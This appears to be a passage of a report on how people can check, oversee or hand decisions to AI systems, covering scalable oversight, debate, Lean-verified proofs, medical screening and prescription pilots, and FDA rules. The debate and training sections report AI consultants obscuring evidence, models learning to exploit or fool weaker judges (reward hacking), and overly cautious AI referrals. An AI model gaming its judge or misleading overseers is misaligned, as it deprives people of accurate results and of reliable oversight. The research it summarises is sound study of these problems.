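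A system can show how much each piece of evidence counts for or against a conclusion by using the weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio λ that Heckerman used to interpret certainty factors. Suppose a dermatologist wonders whether a mole is a melanoma. In this invented example, an irregular border is four times as likely in melanomas as in harmless moles, so λ is 4 and the border counts in favour of melanoma. An even colour is half as likely in melanomas, so λ is 0.5 and the colour counts against it. If the two features are independent, together they double the odds of melanoma. The dermatologist can see what each feature contributes, and can discount the border if a recent scratch explains it.

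Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested this approach in experiments with people. Participants who used it made more accurate decisions than those given recommendations or only explanations, and they relied less on the AI. Underreliance was slightly higher than with recommendations. The higher accuracy suggests that people used the evidence better and did not just become more suspicious, but relying less on the AI in general could also raise accuracy if people were better at the task than the AI.

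Fok and Weld give a reason why comparing options could help. Suppose a maze has three exits and the question is which one is closest. A path to the recommended exit doesn't show that the other two are further away, but the shortest path to each exit would let the user compare them. They predict that people would do better with all three paths, but they did not test this. (A related proposal has two AI models argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge.)

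Evaluative AI takes effort to use. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) acknowledges that people may prefer a simple recommendation, and describes evaluative AI as a better fit for experts who make important decisions and have time to explore the options. Miller himself accepts that recommendations may work better when an organisation has to make a large number of decisions.

Untrained people may not even know which possibilities to ask about. The man with the sudden headache would have to think of a brain haemorrhage before he could ask for the evidence for it. A system could list the possibilities for him, but he would then depend on its list and still have to weigh symptoms whose importance he doesn't know. The exam experiment is slightly encouraging. On problems that people said they didn't know how to solve, they judged 56.7% of answers correctly when they saw arguments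 for and against, compared with 46.7% when they saw only the answer. But they did about as well when they saw a reasoning trace or its summary instead.

### Declining to give advice

With abstention, the system withholds weak advice, so users no longer decide whether to accept it. Suppose the system with 1,000 recommendations withholds the 200 that are only 70% likely to be right. The advice users see is then right 95% of the time instead of 90%, so even someone who accepts all of it will accept fewer errors.

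Someone still has to decide the other 200 cases. If novices decide them alone and are right 30% of the time, they get 60 right, whereas the system would have got 140 right. Accuracy across all 1,000 cases then falls from 90% to 82%. If the system instead refers these cases to a specialist who is right 85% of the time, accuracy rises from 90% to 93%.

Abstention may also change how people treat the advice they do receive. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each time, people answered first, then saw an AI's advice and could change their choice. For half of them, the AI always gave advice. The others learned that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and on two of the decisions they saw "No advice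 available" instead.

The researchers then compared how often people switched to the AI's recommendation in the last two decisions, when everyone received advice.

| How people rated their own financial expertise | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% ("experts") | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect of abstention differed significantly between people who saw themselves as experts and those who did not, but the fall in the second group could have been due to chance. People's actual accuracy did not predict how they responded to abstention.

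Abstention seems to have kept the self-rated experts from becoming less receptive to advice, rather than making them more receptive. Among those whose first answer was wrong, acceptance fell from 56.7% to 41.4% over the session when the AI always advised. When it sometimes abstained, acceptance rose from 60.6% to 67.2%, a change that could be chance. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that experts tire of comparing their view with the AI's, and those in the abstention group reported less mental effort. But the researchers estimate that the reduced effort accounts for only about 2 percentage points of extra acceptance, so most of the 15-point difference needs another explanation.

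The experiment doesn't show whether abstention helps people tell good advice from bad, because the AI abstained at random and never gave wrong advice. Accepting more advice was therefore bound to help people whose first answer was wrong, and the experts' final answers did improve. With a system that is sometimes wrong, the same receptiveness could lead them to accept more errors.

The dermatologists ignored most of the correct advice they received, so for specialists like them, being more receptive would probably be worth that risk. People who know little about the subject already accept most advice. They would benefit mainly from a system that withholds its worst recommendations, and only if it refers them to someone who can answer the question.

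## How can advice be checked when it exceeds what any human expert knows?

A system can refer a hard case to a specialist only if some specialist is more likely to get it right. Most of the experiments described so far also relied on such specialists, because researchers needed right answers to score the advice against. If a system surpasses every expert, nobody can supply those answers, so even measuring its accuracy becomes difficult.

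Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95% of the time, the best panel of experts manages 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. The system and the panel will disagree on 14% of questions. A researcher who graded the system using the panel's answers would put its accuracy at 86%, below the panel's 90%, although the system is right in about two-thirds of the disagreements.

### Supervision by people who know less

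Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods of supervising systems that may outperform people. To test such a method, they need a task with known answers, so they choose one that experts can do and let only non-experts supervise the model. Ajeya Cotra proposed this design in 2021 and called it sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between the non-experts' and the experts'.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe a test in which non-experts try to get reliable answers from a model that knows more than they do, without using anything an expert has said or written. Experts take part only at the end, when they score the result. For instance, people with no medical training might try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, and doctors would then judge whether they had succeeded.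 If a method keeps passing such tests, people have some reason to use it where no expert can score the result.

In their own, simpler experiment, Bowman and colleagues used answer keys instead of experts and allowed participants only to chat with the model. Participants answered either specialised exam questions or questions about a roughly 5,000-word story, with five minutes for each question.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
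|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than people alone or the model alone. Some asked about each possible answer in a separate conversation, to see whether the model's responses contradicted each other. Others asked for a quotation from the story and looked it up.

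The results come from only four people per task. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which would be impossible if no expert knew it. They were overconfident, too. When their combined votes on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, the answer was right 81% of the time.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found that people who had more than one exchange with the model about an exam question were less likely to get it right, though they may have talked longer about harder questions. Recchia and colleagues suggest that some of the gain comes from people simply answering the questions they know and copying the model on the rest. Someone who knows 30 answers out of 100, and copies a model that is right on 60% of the rest, will get 72 right without being able to judge any of the model's answers. This is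 no better than always copying the model once the model can answer every question the person can.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In one, 192 people were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after questioning a model, but they would have been right 75% of the time if they had copied its initial answers. In the other, 106 freelancers saw a model's answers, 75% of which were right, and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. They were right 73% to 74% of the time. The research made them more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

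Participants in the first experiment sometimes overcame a wrong answer by getting the model to contradict itself. This wouldn't work on a model whose wrong answers are consistent with each other.

### Two models and a judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge picks one. The judge might never find the clause in a long contract that disproves an answer, but the opposing debater can point to it. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

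Khan and colleagues (2024) tested debate between language models that could read a story the judge couldn't see. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. More persuasive debaters improved judges' accuracy further, but as consultants became stronger, judges agreed with them more often and became less accurate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that when people questioned a consultant in an earlier study, many of their errors arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

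Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic problems where the weaker AI judges saw the same information as the debaters. Debate had a smaller advantage on these problems and did not consistently beat having the judge answer directly. The earlier gains may therefore have come partly from debaters quoting the passage the judge needed, much as showing people evidence helped them in the experiments on decision aids.

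In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve a programming or logic problem and defend its answer. A critic stated whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged the answer. Adding the critic helped in three of five combinations of models, compared with giving the judge only the defence, mostly because the judge's approval rate for wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

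In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising right answers, and the judge checked much less itself once it had the critic's opinion. A useful objection gives the judge something to test, such as an input that makes a program fail. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule, but the result suggests that one criticism the judge can check helps more than a long debate.

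People seem to gain more from debate than weak AI judges do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments in which 507 people chose between true and false claims about little-known developments in science and technology. About half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the share who chose the true claim from 41.3% to 57.6%, while talking to a single consultant made no significant difference. Even after debate, the share was not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

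Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also had panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss a debate, after instructing some copies to hold a false belief about its topic. Judges that alone had the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while those that alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, judges corrected wrong answers more often than they abandoned right ones.

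Developers can also use debate to train models. When a weaker AI judge scores a model's answers during training, the model may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that adding a critic reduced this on mathematics problems, but warns that, without constraints on the model and the critic, the critic may learn to exploit the judge instead. The researchers could measure the problem because they knew the correct answers. Without those answers, they could not have told from the judge's scores whether a model was getting better at mathematics or at fooling the judge.

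### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

In mathematics, a computer can sometimes check a proof that no human expert can judge. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. A proof in Lean begins with a statement of the claim, and every step must follow from axioms, definitions or proven results. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any fails. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or whether any human can follow it, so people can accept a proof from a system that knows far more mathematics than they do.

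The guarantee applies to the claim as written in Lean, which may not be the claim the mathematician had in mind. Twin primes are pairs of prime numbers that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A mathematician can state that there are infinitely many by writing that for every number n there is a prime p, greater than n, such that p + 2 is also prime. If the mathematician leaves out "greater than n", the claim becomes trivial, because p = 3 works for every n. Lean would accept a very short proof, and a careless reader might think the twin prime conjecture had been proved.

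Someone therefore has to read the formal claim and the definitions it uses. This is usually much less work than reading the proof, but in advanced mathematics it still takes a specialist.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. The next day the company revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others because of a sign error, which had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used.

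A proof checker catches such slips. Human readers can miss them because a proof in ordinary mathematical prose leaves out steps that the reader is expected to fill in, and only someone who knows the field can tell whether those steps work. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof.

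Specialists may struggle to follow these proofs too. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. When she asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the best-known results, its reply described the result as "a serious hallucination". Either the proof or the reply could be wrong, and someone who can't follow the proof can't tell which.

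Human review is also slow. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that experts usually take months or even years to review a major result. If each family has one main result, about 216 main results have no Lean proof, and reviewing them at three months each would take one specialist 54 years. By contrast, the model used about as much computing power on an average result as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and thought only seven were relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Only one had a Lean proof.

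Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. These failures could help readers estimate how often the model produces a convincing but wrong proof, which matters only for results without a Lean proof. Readers can't estimate this rate from the success of the Lean-checked results, because the proofs that nobody has managed to formalise may be the ones with mistakes.

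Lean, a program that checks whether proofs are valid, doesn't check whether a result is new or important. OpenAI published ten results in August, each with a machine-checkable proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). Scientific American reported that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

### Which practical decisions resemble mathematics

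People can check practical advice in a similar way if they can state exactly what requirements a good answer must meet. A program might produce a hospital's staff rota by a method no manager understands, but another program can confirm in seconds that every shift has enough nurses and that nobody works more than 48 hours a week. The manager can still make the kind of mistake found in the twin-prime claim. If nobody entered the requirement for an experienced nurse on every night shift, the checker will approve a rota that leaves two new nurses in charge.

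Programmers can also prove that software meets a written specification, for example that a transfer between two bank accounts never changes their combined balance. The proof doesn't show that the customer wanted the transfer.

Proof alone cannot settle a medical diagnosis, a lending decision or the choice of a military target, because the answer depends on facts about the world. Nobody can derive from definitions that a shadow on an X-ray is cancer, that a borrower will repay a loan or that a particular man is a militant. Part of such a decision may still be checkable. For example, a program can confirm that a prescription follows MYCIN's rule against clindamycin for patients with meningitis, but not that the rule is right or that the patient has meningitis.

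### When a track record can replace understanding

When nobody can prove a decision right, people can check how earlier recommendations turned out. This works well for weather forecasts. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on several hundred days, anyone can check whether it rained on about 70% of them, without understanding the atmosphere.

Immediate feedback may not teach users to spot a system's mistakes. In a study by Bowman and colleagues, participants saw the right answer after each of 100 questions, but their accuracy with the model rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first half and the second.

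A detailed record of when a system has been right can help people decide which of its recommendations to accept. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had an AI system repeatedly check 1,918 sentences from a chatbot's answers for factual accuracy. They measured its confidence by the share of its ratings that agreed. The system rated 87.7% of all the sentences correctly, but only 60.5% of the 280 on which it was least confident. Human raters, voting by majority, rated 71.3% of those 280 correctly, so giving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. But the researchers knew at what level of confidence to hand sentences to people only because careful human raters had already established which sentences were accurate.

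Specialists who can't name the right answer may still be able to rule out wrong ones. A cardiologist might not know what disease a patient has but be sure that it isn't heart failure. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to estimate a system's accuracy from partial judgements like this. In a simple case, each question has five options, and a specialist rules out one of the four wrong ones at random. A wrong answer from the system then has a one in four chance of being the option ruled out. If the specialists rule out 5% of the system's answers, about 20% of its answers are wrong. This method estimates how often the system is wrong but doesn't identify most of its individual errors.

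When failures are rare but disastrous, a track record needs many more cases to be useful. If a system has had no serious failure in N independent cases, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/N. To show that fewer than one recommendation in 1,000 leads to disaster, one needs about 3,000 outcomes without a disaster, from a system that hasn't changed in the meantime. A bank that screens card payments can make 3,000 decisions in a day and learn within weeks which payments customers dispute. A hospital that makes 600 five-year survival predictions a year needs five years to make 3,000 of them and another five to see how the last ones turn out. A company that asks for advice on two takeovers a year would need 1,500 years to reach 3,000 cases.

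## When is it better to let the system decide?

An organisation should let a system decide when the system is more accurate than its user and the user can't tell its errors from its successes. Even with plenty of time, the user's review will then either change nothing or make the results worse. Review can also take too long, which is one reason a bank doesn't ask a clerk to approve every decision its program makes about a card payment.

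A reviewer with some ability to spot errors may still lower the system's accuracy, as the novice in the earlier example did.

### Where the argument can fail

A system that is 90% accurate in testing may do worse in practice. The language models in the Oxford trial did well when researchers gave them all the facts, but real users left facts out. Letting a model decide would not solve this problem, because the patient would still have to describe the illness.

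However, lower accuracy doesn't by itself justify keeping a reviewer. Recchia and colleagues cite a study of three difficult tasks in which people working with an AI did no better than the AI alone on cases unlike those it had learned from. A system's owner should find out whether it does badly on unfamiliar cases before using it, and shouldn't count on users to compensate if it does.

Some errors are obvious even to laypeople. A patient doesn't need medical training to object when a pharmacy gives them a drug they stopped taking last year. Organisations can use such knowledge without asking people to approve every decision. For instance, a system could ask each patient whether they still take a drug, and withhold it if the answer is no.

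People may also be owed a human decision. Someone who might lose custody of a child may want a person to hear their reasons, consider an exception and answer for the outcome, even if a program would make fewer mistakes. Greater accuracy doesn't answer this objection. But an official who approves whatever a program recommends doesn't provide such a decision either, so the objection supports a thorough human decision or a serious appeal. The objection matters less in eye screening, where a patient with diabetes probably cares more about whether their retina is damaged than about who looked at the photograph.

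### Experiments on people and AI together

Experiments can test the argument by measuring how well the person performs alone, the AI alone, and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation.

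People did better with AI than without it (g = 0.64). But the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). At −0.23, the average combination would score higher than only about 41% of the results from the better one working alone. The losses and gains varied greatly:

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two alone (g) |
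|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks (choosing from fixed options) | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks (producing open-ended content) | +0.19 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 |
| Person better alone | +0.46 |

When the AI alone did better than the person alone, adding the person lowered performance, as the argument predicts. In one series of experiments, an AI judging whether hotel reviews were fake was right 73% of the time. People were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy it. On pictures of birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

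Both tasks left room for improvement. If the AI's mistakes were unrelated to the people's, at least one of the two was right for about 88% of the hotel reviews and 95% of the birds. The people judging hotel reviews apparently couldn't tell whether they or the AI was right.

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the results are weak evidence about other ways of combining people and AI. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, and their average gain (g = 0.22) could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks had better results than decision tasks because they mix parts that need human insight with routine parts that AI does well. The gain for creation tasks could also be due to chance, since it comes from only 34 results, but the difference between creation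 and decision tasks was statistically significant.

An organisation can't simply apply the average loss to its own work, because it has to know beforehand whether its staff or the AI would do better alone. The researchers could tell from the scores. Recchia and colleagues also point out that the 2024 analysis found no overall loss or gain in the experiments from 2022 and 2023.

The loss reappeared in newer research, though. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers. People again did better with AI than alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 results included a measurement of the AI alone, and in those the combination did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35). Without the outlying experiments, the difference was smaller (g = −0.20) but still statistically significant. Combinations did better when people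 and AI handled different parts of the task, but those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways.

AI agents found the papers for this analysis, chose which to include and extracted the numbers, so the analysis is itself an example of letting a system decide. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. An AI from a different developer also checked the numbers from 30 papers and found no mistakes. By the 3/N rule, this shows only that probably fewer than about 10% of the papers contain a mistake that this AI would detect.

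### A test for diabetic eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina from diabetes, is the main cause of blindness among working-age Americans. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina in primary care clinics and determines whether the patient should see an eye specialist. It was the first program in any field of medicine authorised to do this kind of screening without a doctor interpreting the images.

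The clinics that needed the program to detect diabetic retinopathy had no eye specialist to review its results, so its maker had to show that it was accurate enough to decide without one. A trial of whether it helped specialists would not have shown this. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care clinics. The clinics' own staff, who had never photographed an eye before, took the photographs after four hours of training.

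The program first checked the quality of the photographs and prompted the operator to take new ones if necessary. After three failed attempts, the operator widened the patient's pupils with drops and tried again. The program then reported that it had detected more than mild disease, that it had not, or that the images were too poor.

Certified photographers also took wider, three-dimensional photographs and scans of each patient's eyes. Three experienced readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs without seeing the program's output. IDx, which makes the program, paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the program beforehand and kept the images and results from IDx until the end.

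Full results were available for 819 participants:

| | Program detected disease | Program did not detect disease |
|---|---|---|
| 198 people with more than mild disease | 173 | 25 |
| 621 people without it | 65 | 556 |

After statistical adjustment, the program caught 87.2% of the people with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it, exceeding the goals of 85% and 82.5% set with the FDA. However, the confidence interval for the first figure runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true rate could be below the goal. The statistical test only had to rule out a rate of 75%.

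An almost identical version had caught 97% of cases in a laboratory study. A clinic that relied on that figure would have expected the program to miss about six of the 198 people, but it missed 25. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the difference to less skilled photographers, more typical patients and a stricter comparison, against specialist photographs that covered more than twice as much of the retina as the program's.

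The program could still find more disease than specialists do, because it reaches people who don't see a specialist. If only half of the people with retinopathy are examined on time, even a flawless specialist will find only half of the cases by then. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites a randomised trial in which an autonomous test raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their screening to 100%.

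The consequences of mistakes are also fairly mild. A false alarm leads to a specialist's examination, which should prevent unnecessary treatment. A missed case is worse, but the program detected all 16 people with the most advanced form of the disease, and guidelines call for another examination within a year. As *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* explains, the program decides who needs a referral and doesn't make the final diagnosis.

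The program also doesn't look for other eye diseases. It didn't flag 13 people with changes that can indicate macular degeneration or six with a possible sign of glaucoma. A patient who hears that it found nothing might wrongly conclude that their eyes are healthy.

The maker accepted liability for the decision by contract in return for removing the doctor from it. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls this arrangement exceptional. It makes sense to hold the maker liable because the clinic can't judge the program's output, while the maker can test and improve the program.

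### Prescription renewals in Utah

Clinics began using the eye test to make decisions only after it had passed its trial, whereas Utah is testing a decision-making system while patients already use it. In January 2026, the state announced an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws technically don't allow this, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

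The AI asks patients about side effects, allergies and whether the drug still works, and checks for interactions with other drugs. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, and covers about 190 drugs. It can't start a treatment, change one or renew a controlled substance. It has to refer complicated cases to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can always ask for one.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out three phases of physician review for prescription renewals by an AI. In the first, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, physicians review renewals soon after the AI issues them, and in the third they check only a random sample.

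The department was replying to the state's medical licensing board, most of whose members had asked it to suspend the pilot. The department refused because physicians were still approving every renewal. The American College of Physicians also objected to renewals without a physician's review, arguing that renewals are more complex than they look and may be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

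Doctronic's earlier evidence came from urgent care rather than prescription renewal. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Doctronic's AI had matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. Urgent care patients usually have a new problem, while someone renewing a prescription may have developed a side effect so slowly that they don't connect it with the drug.

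Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the results of the first five months. For every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended about 720 renewals and referred 280 cases to a physician. Physicians agreed with about 655 of the renewals and wanted more information about the other 65. A second physician reviewed those 65 and thought most were fine. At least one physician approved 97% of the recommended renewals. Physicians considered about 87 of the 280 referrals overly cautious.

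These figures are encouraging but weak evidence of safety. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. Apparently only the doubtful renewals got a second opinion, so the second physician could correct excessive caution but not a mistaken approval. The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a symptom, the AI and the physician would probably make the same mistake.

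About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence of benefits. Because a physician was still approving every prescription renewal seven months after the launch, the published results show how often physicians agree with the AI, not what would happen if it decided alone.

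Utah has since gone further with another company. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that in October Nolla Health began using AI to choose among eight acne creams and gels for new patients. Physicians review the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance, the next 400 patients' afterwards, and then at least 10% each month. If none of the first 500 patients suffers serious harm, we could say with 95% confidence only that the risk is below about 0.6%. That level of assurance may be enough for an acne cream but would be far too low for a heart drug.

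### Dividing the cases

An organisation can let the system decide the cases it handles well and refer the rest to someone competent, rather than giving every decision to one or the other. The eye test and the Utah pilot both work this way, and they show how a referral can go wrong.

Staff may misunderstand what a referral means. The eye program rated the images of 33 participants too poor to grade, and ten of these participants had the disease. A specialist can find those ten if the clinic refers all 33, but if staff treat "insufficient quality" as a negative result, the number of missed cases rises from 25 to 35.

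A system can also be confidently wrong. The 25 people whose disease the program missed had images it accepted as good enough, so no specialist would have seen them. Referral helps with cases the system marks as doubtful, but someone has to check a sample of the others to estimate how many errors remain.

Referrals cost money, so there is pressure to reduce them. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Suppose this turned all 87 overly cautious referrals into automatic renewals, along with one in ten of the 193 referrals that physicians considered appropriate. Then 19 out of every 1,000 patients would get an automatic renewal when they should have seen a physician. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the state's AI office welcomes the caution for now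 and says it isn't rushing to reduce it.

The referred patient also has to reach the specialist. If only 60% of the 173 people with detected disease went to their appointment, specialists would see about 104 of the 198 people who needed them. The program would still detect 87% of the people with the disease, but the whole procedure would work for only about half of them. If the specialist has too many referrals to examine each patient properly, or sees only the system's summary, the specialist's decision may be no better than the system's.

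### Conditions for letting a system decide

The task should be narrow enough that people can say in advance what counts as a mistake. The eye test, for example, answers one question about one disease. This fits the finding by Edwards, Duan and Robins that systems replaced decision makers effectively in operational and tactical decisions but had limitations in strategic ones. But a narrow task can grow, and the Stanford health law scholar Michelle Mello warns, according to TechTarget, that once an organisation has accepted a system, its vendor may be able to change it significantly with much less scrutiny.

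Someone must also be able to observe the outcomes. Specialists can photograph a patient's eyes again and see whether the program was right. The harm from a wrongly renewed prescription may take months to appear, and the patient may never link it to the renewal. The Polish job centres couldn't have met this condition, because they never saw how people would have done if assigned a different profile.

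Tests should cover the whole procedure, including the equipment, the people who operate it and what happens after a referral. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes how the maker of the eye test adapted it to a cheaper handheld camera that photographs less of the retina. The maker ran a new study at eight primary care clinics rather than reuse the 2018 figures, which came from a different camera.

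Monitoring has to replace the information that reviewers used to provide. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* notes that taking clinicians out of the decision also removes their continual feedback. Checking a sample restores some of it, but slowly. If a program writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and one is seriously wrong, a physician who checks 10% at random will come across such an error about once every ten months. Monitoring therefore works better if the organisation also checks the riskiest prescriptions and follows up every report of harm.

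Finally, people need a way to appeal to someone who has the knowledge, time and authority to decide differently. A patient whose renewal the AI refuses knows about the refusal and can ask for a physician, but a patient whose eye disease the program missed may feel nothing for years and has no reason to appeal. Appeals can therefore correct many wrongful refusals, but organisations have to look for wrongful approvals and missed diagnoses themselves.

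## What does the law require of the human, and who is liable?

Many laws treat an expert system more leniently if a person makes the final decision, because a doctor or bank clerk is expected to catch the system's mistakes, so a regulator has less need to. Other laws require organisations to have such a person. When someone suffers harm anyway, the person who approved the recommendation is often the easiest to blame. All of this makes sense only if that person can judge the advice, which the law usually assumes.

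### Competent human intervention

The FDA regulates medical devices in the United States, and software can be a device. *FDA regulations and prescription digital therapeutics* (Watson, Chapman and colleagues, 2023) describes the agency's first policy on such software, a draft from 1987. The draft exempted programs that left an opportunity for "competent human intervention" from registration and premarket notification. Companies had to notify the agency about programs that left no such opportunity. A 1989 draft repeated the policy, and the FDA worked from it for almost 20 years.

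MYCIN would probably have qualified, because a doctor would have seen each recommendation before the patient received a drug. But the phrase could mean someone competent to practise medicine or someone competent to judge the recommendation. MYCIN's intended users were doctors who were competent to practise medicine but lacked the specialist knowledge behind its recommendations.

In December 2016, Congress wrote a more detailed version of the idea into the 21st Century Cures Act. Evans and Ossorio (2018), in *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software after 21st Century Cures*, explain that the software industry had pressed for clarification because it feared a broad programme of regulation. Under the act, decision support software is not a medical device, and so is outside the FDA's control, if its maker intends it to meet four criteria:

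1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendations.

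The exemption from FDA regulation for decision-support software excludes programs that analyse images, so the systems that marked X-rays, mammograms and colonoscopy videos remain under FDA control, however skilled the doctor is. A program may use a radiologist's written report of the same image without losing the exemption, because the report counts as medical information.

### Options that a professional can check

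The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 6 January and reissued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets these criteria. To meet criterion three, software may offer a professional a list of options, a prioritised list, or a list of possible next steps. It may not output a specific diagnosis or treatment, and its maker must not intend it to replace or direct the professional's judgement.

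The program in the opening example, which listed three antibiotics with clindamycin first, could therefore meet criterion three. A program that displayed only clindamycin would fail it, even though a doctor who always picks the first drug would prescribe clindamycin with either program. The criterion applies to the kind of output, not to the doctor's ability to choose between the options.

Criterion four comes closer to that ability. The FDA recommends that makers state who should use the software, for which patients, and what information it needs. They should also describe in plain language how they developed and tested it, including the data they used and the results of clinical studies. For each patient, the software should point out relevant facts and gaps, such as a missing test result. The guidance now adds that the most important information should come first, so that professionals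 can find it among the detail.

Some of this information would help a doctor more than the rest. A warning that the program had no record of a patient's allergies gives the doctor something to check. A summary of clinical studies shows how well the program has performed, which helps the doctor decide whether to use it but not spot its errors.

In one of the FDA's examples, a program lists treatments for kidney failure based on practice guidelines. The agency expects the program's users to have enough time and training to understand those guidelines. Unlike a kidney specialist, a doctor who consults the program because no specialist is available may lack the time or training to do so.

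### One recommendation, and enough time to review it

FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented the January guidance as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the guidance keeps many existing policies and isn't a fundamental shift. The law firm Cooley's *FDA Latest Twist on Digital Health Oversight Brings Big Shift* (2023) argued that the previous version, from 2022, appeared to narrow the exemption compared with both the agency's 2019 draft and the plain words of the statute.

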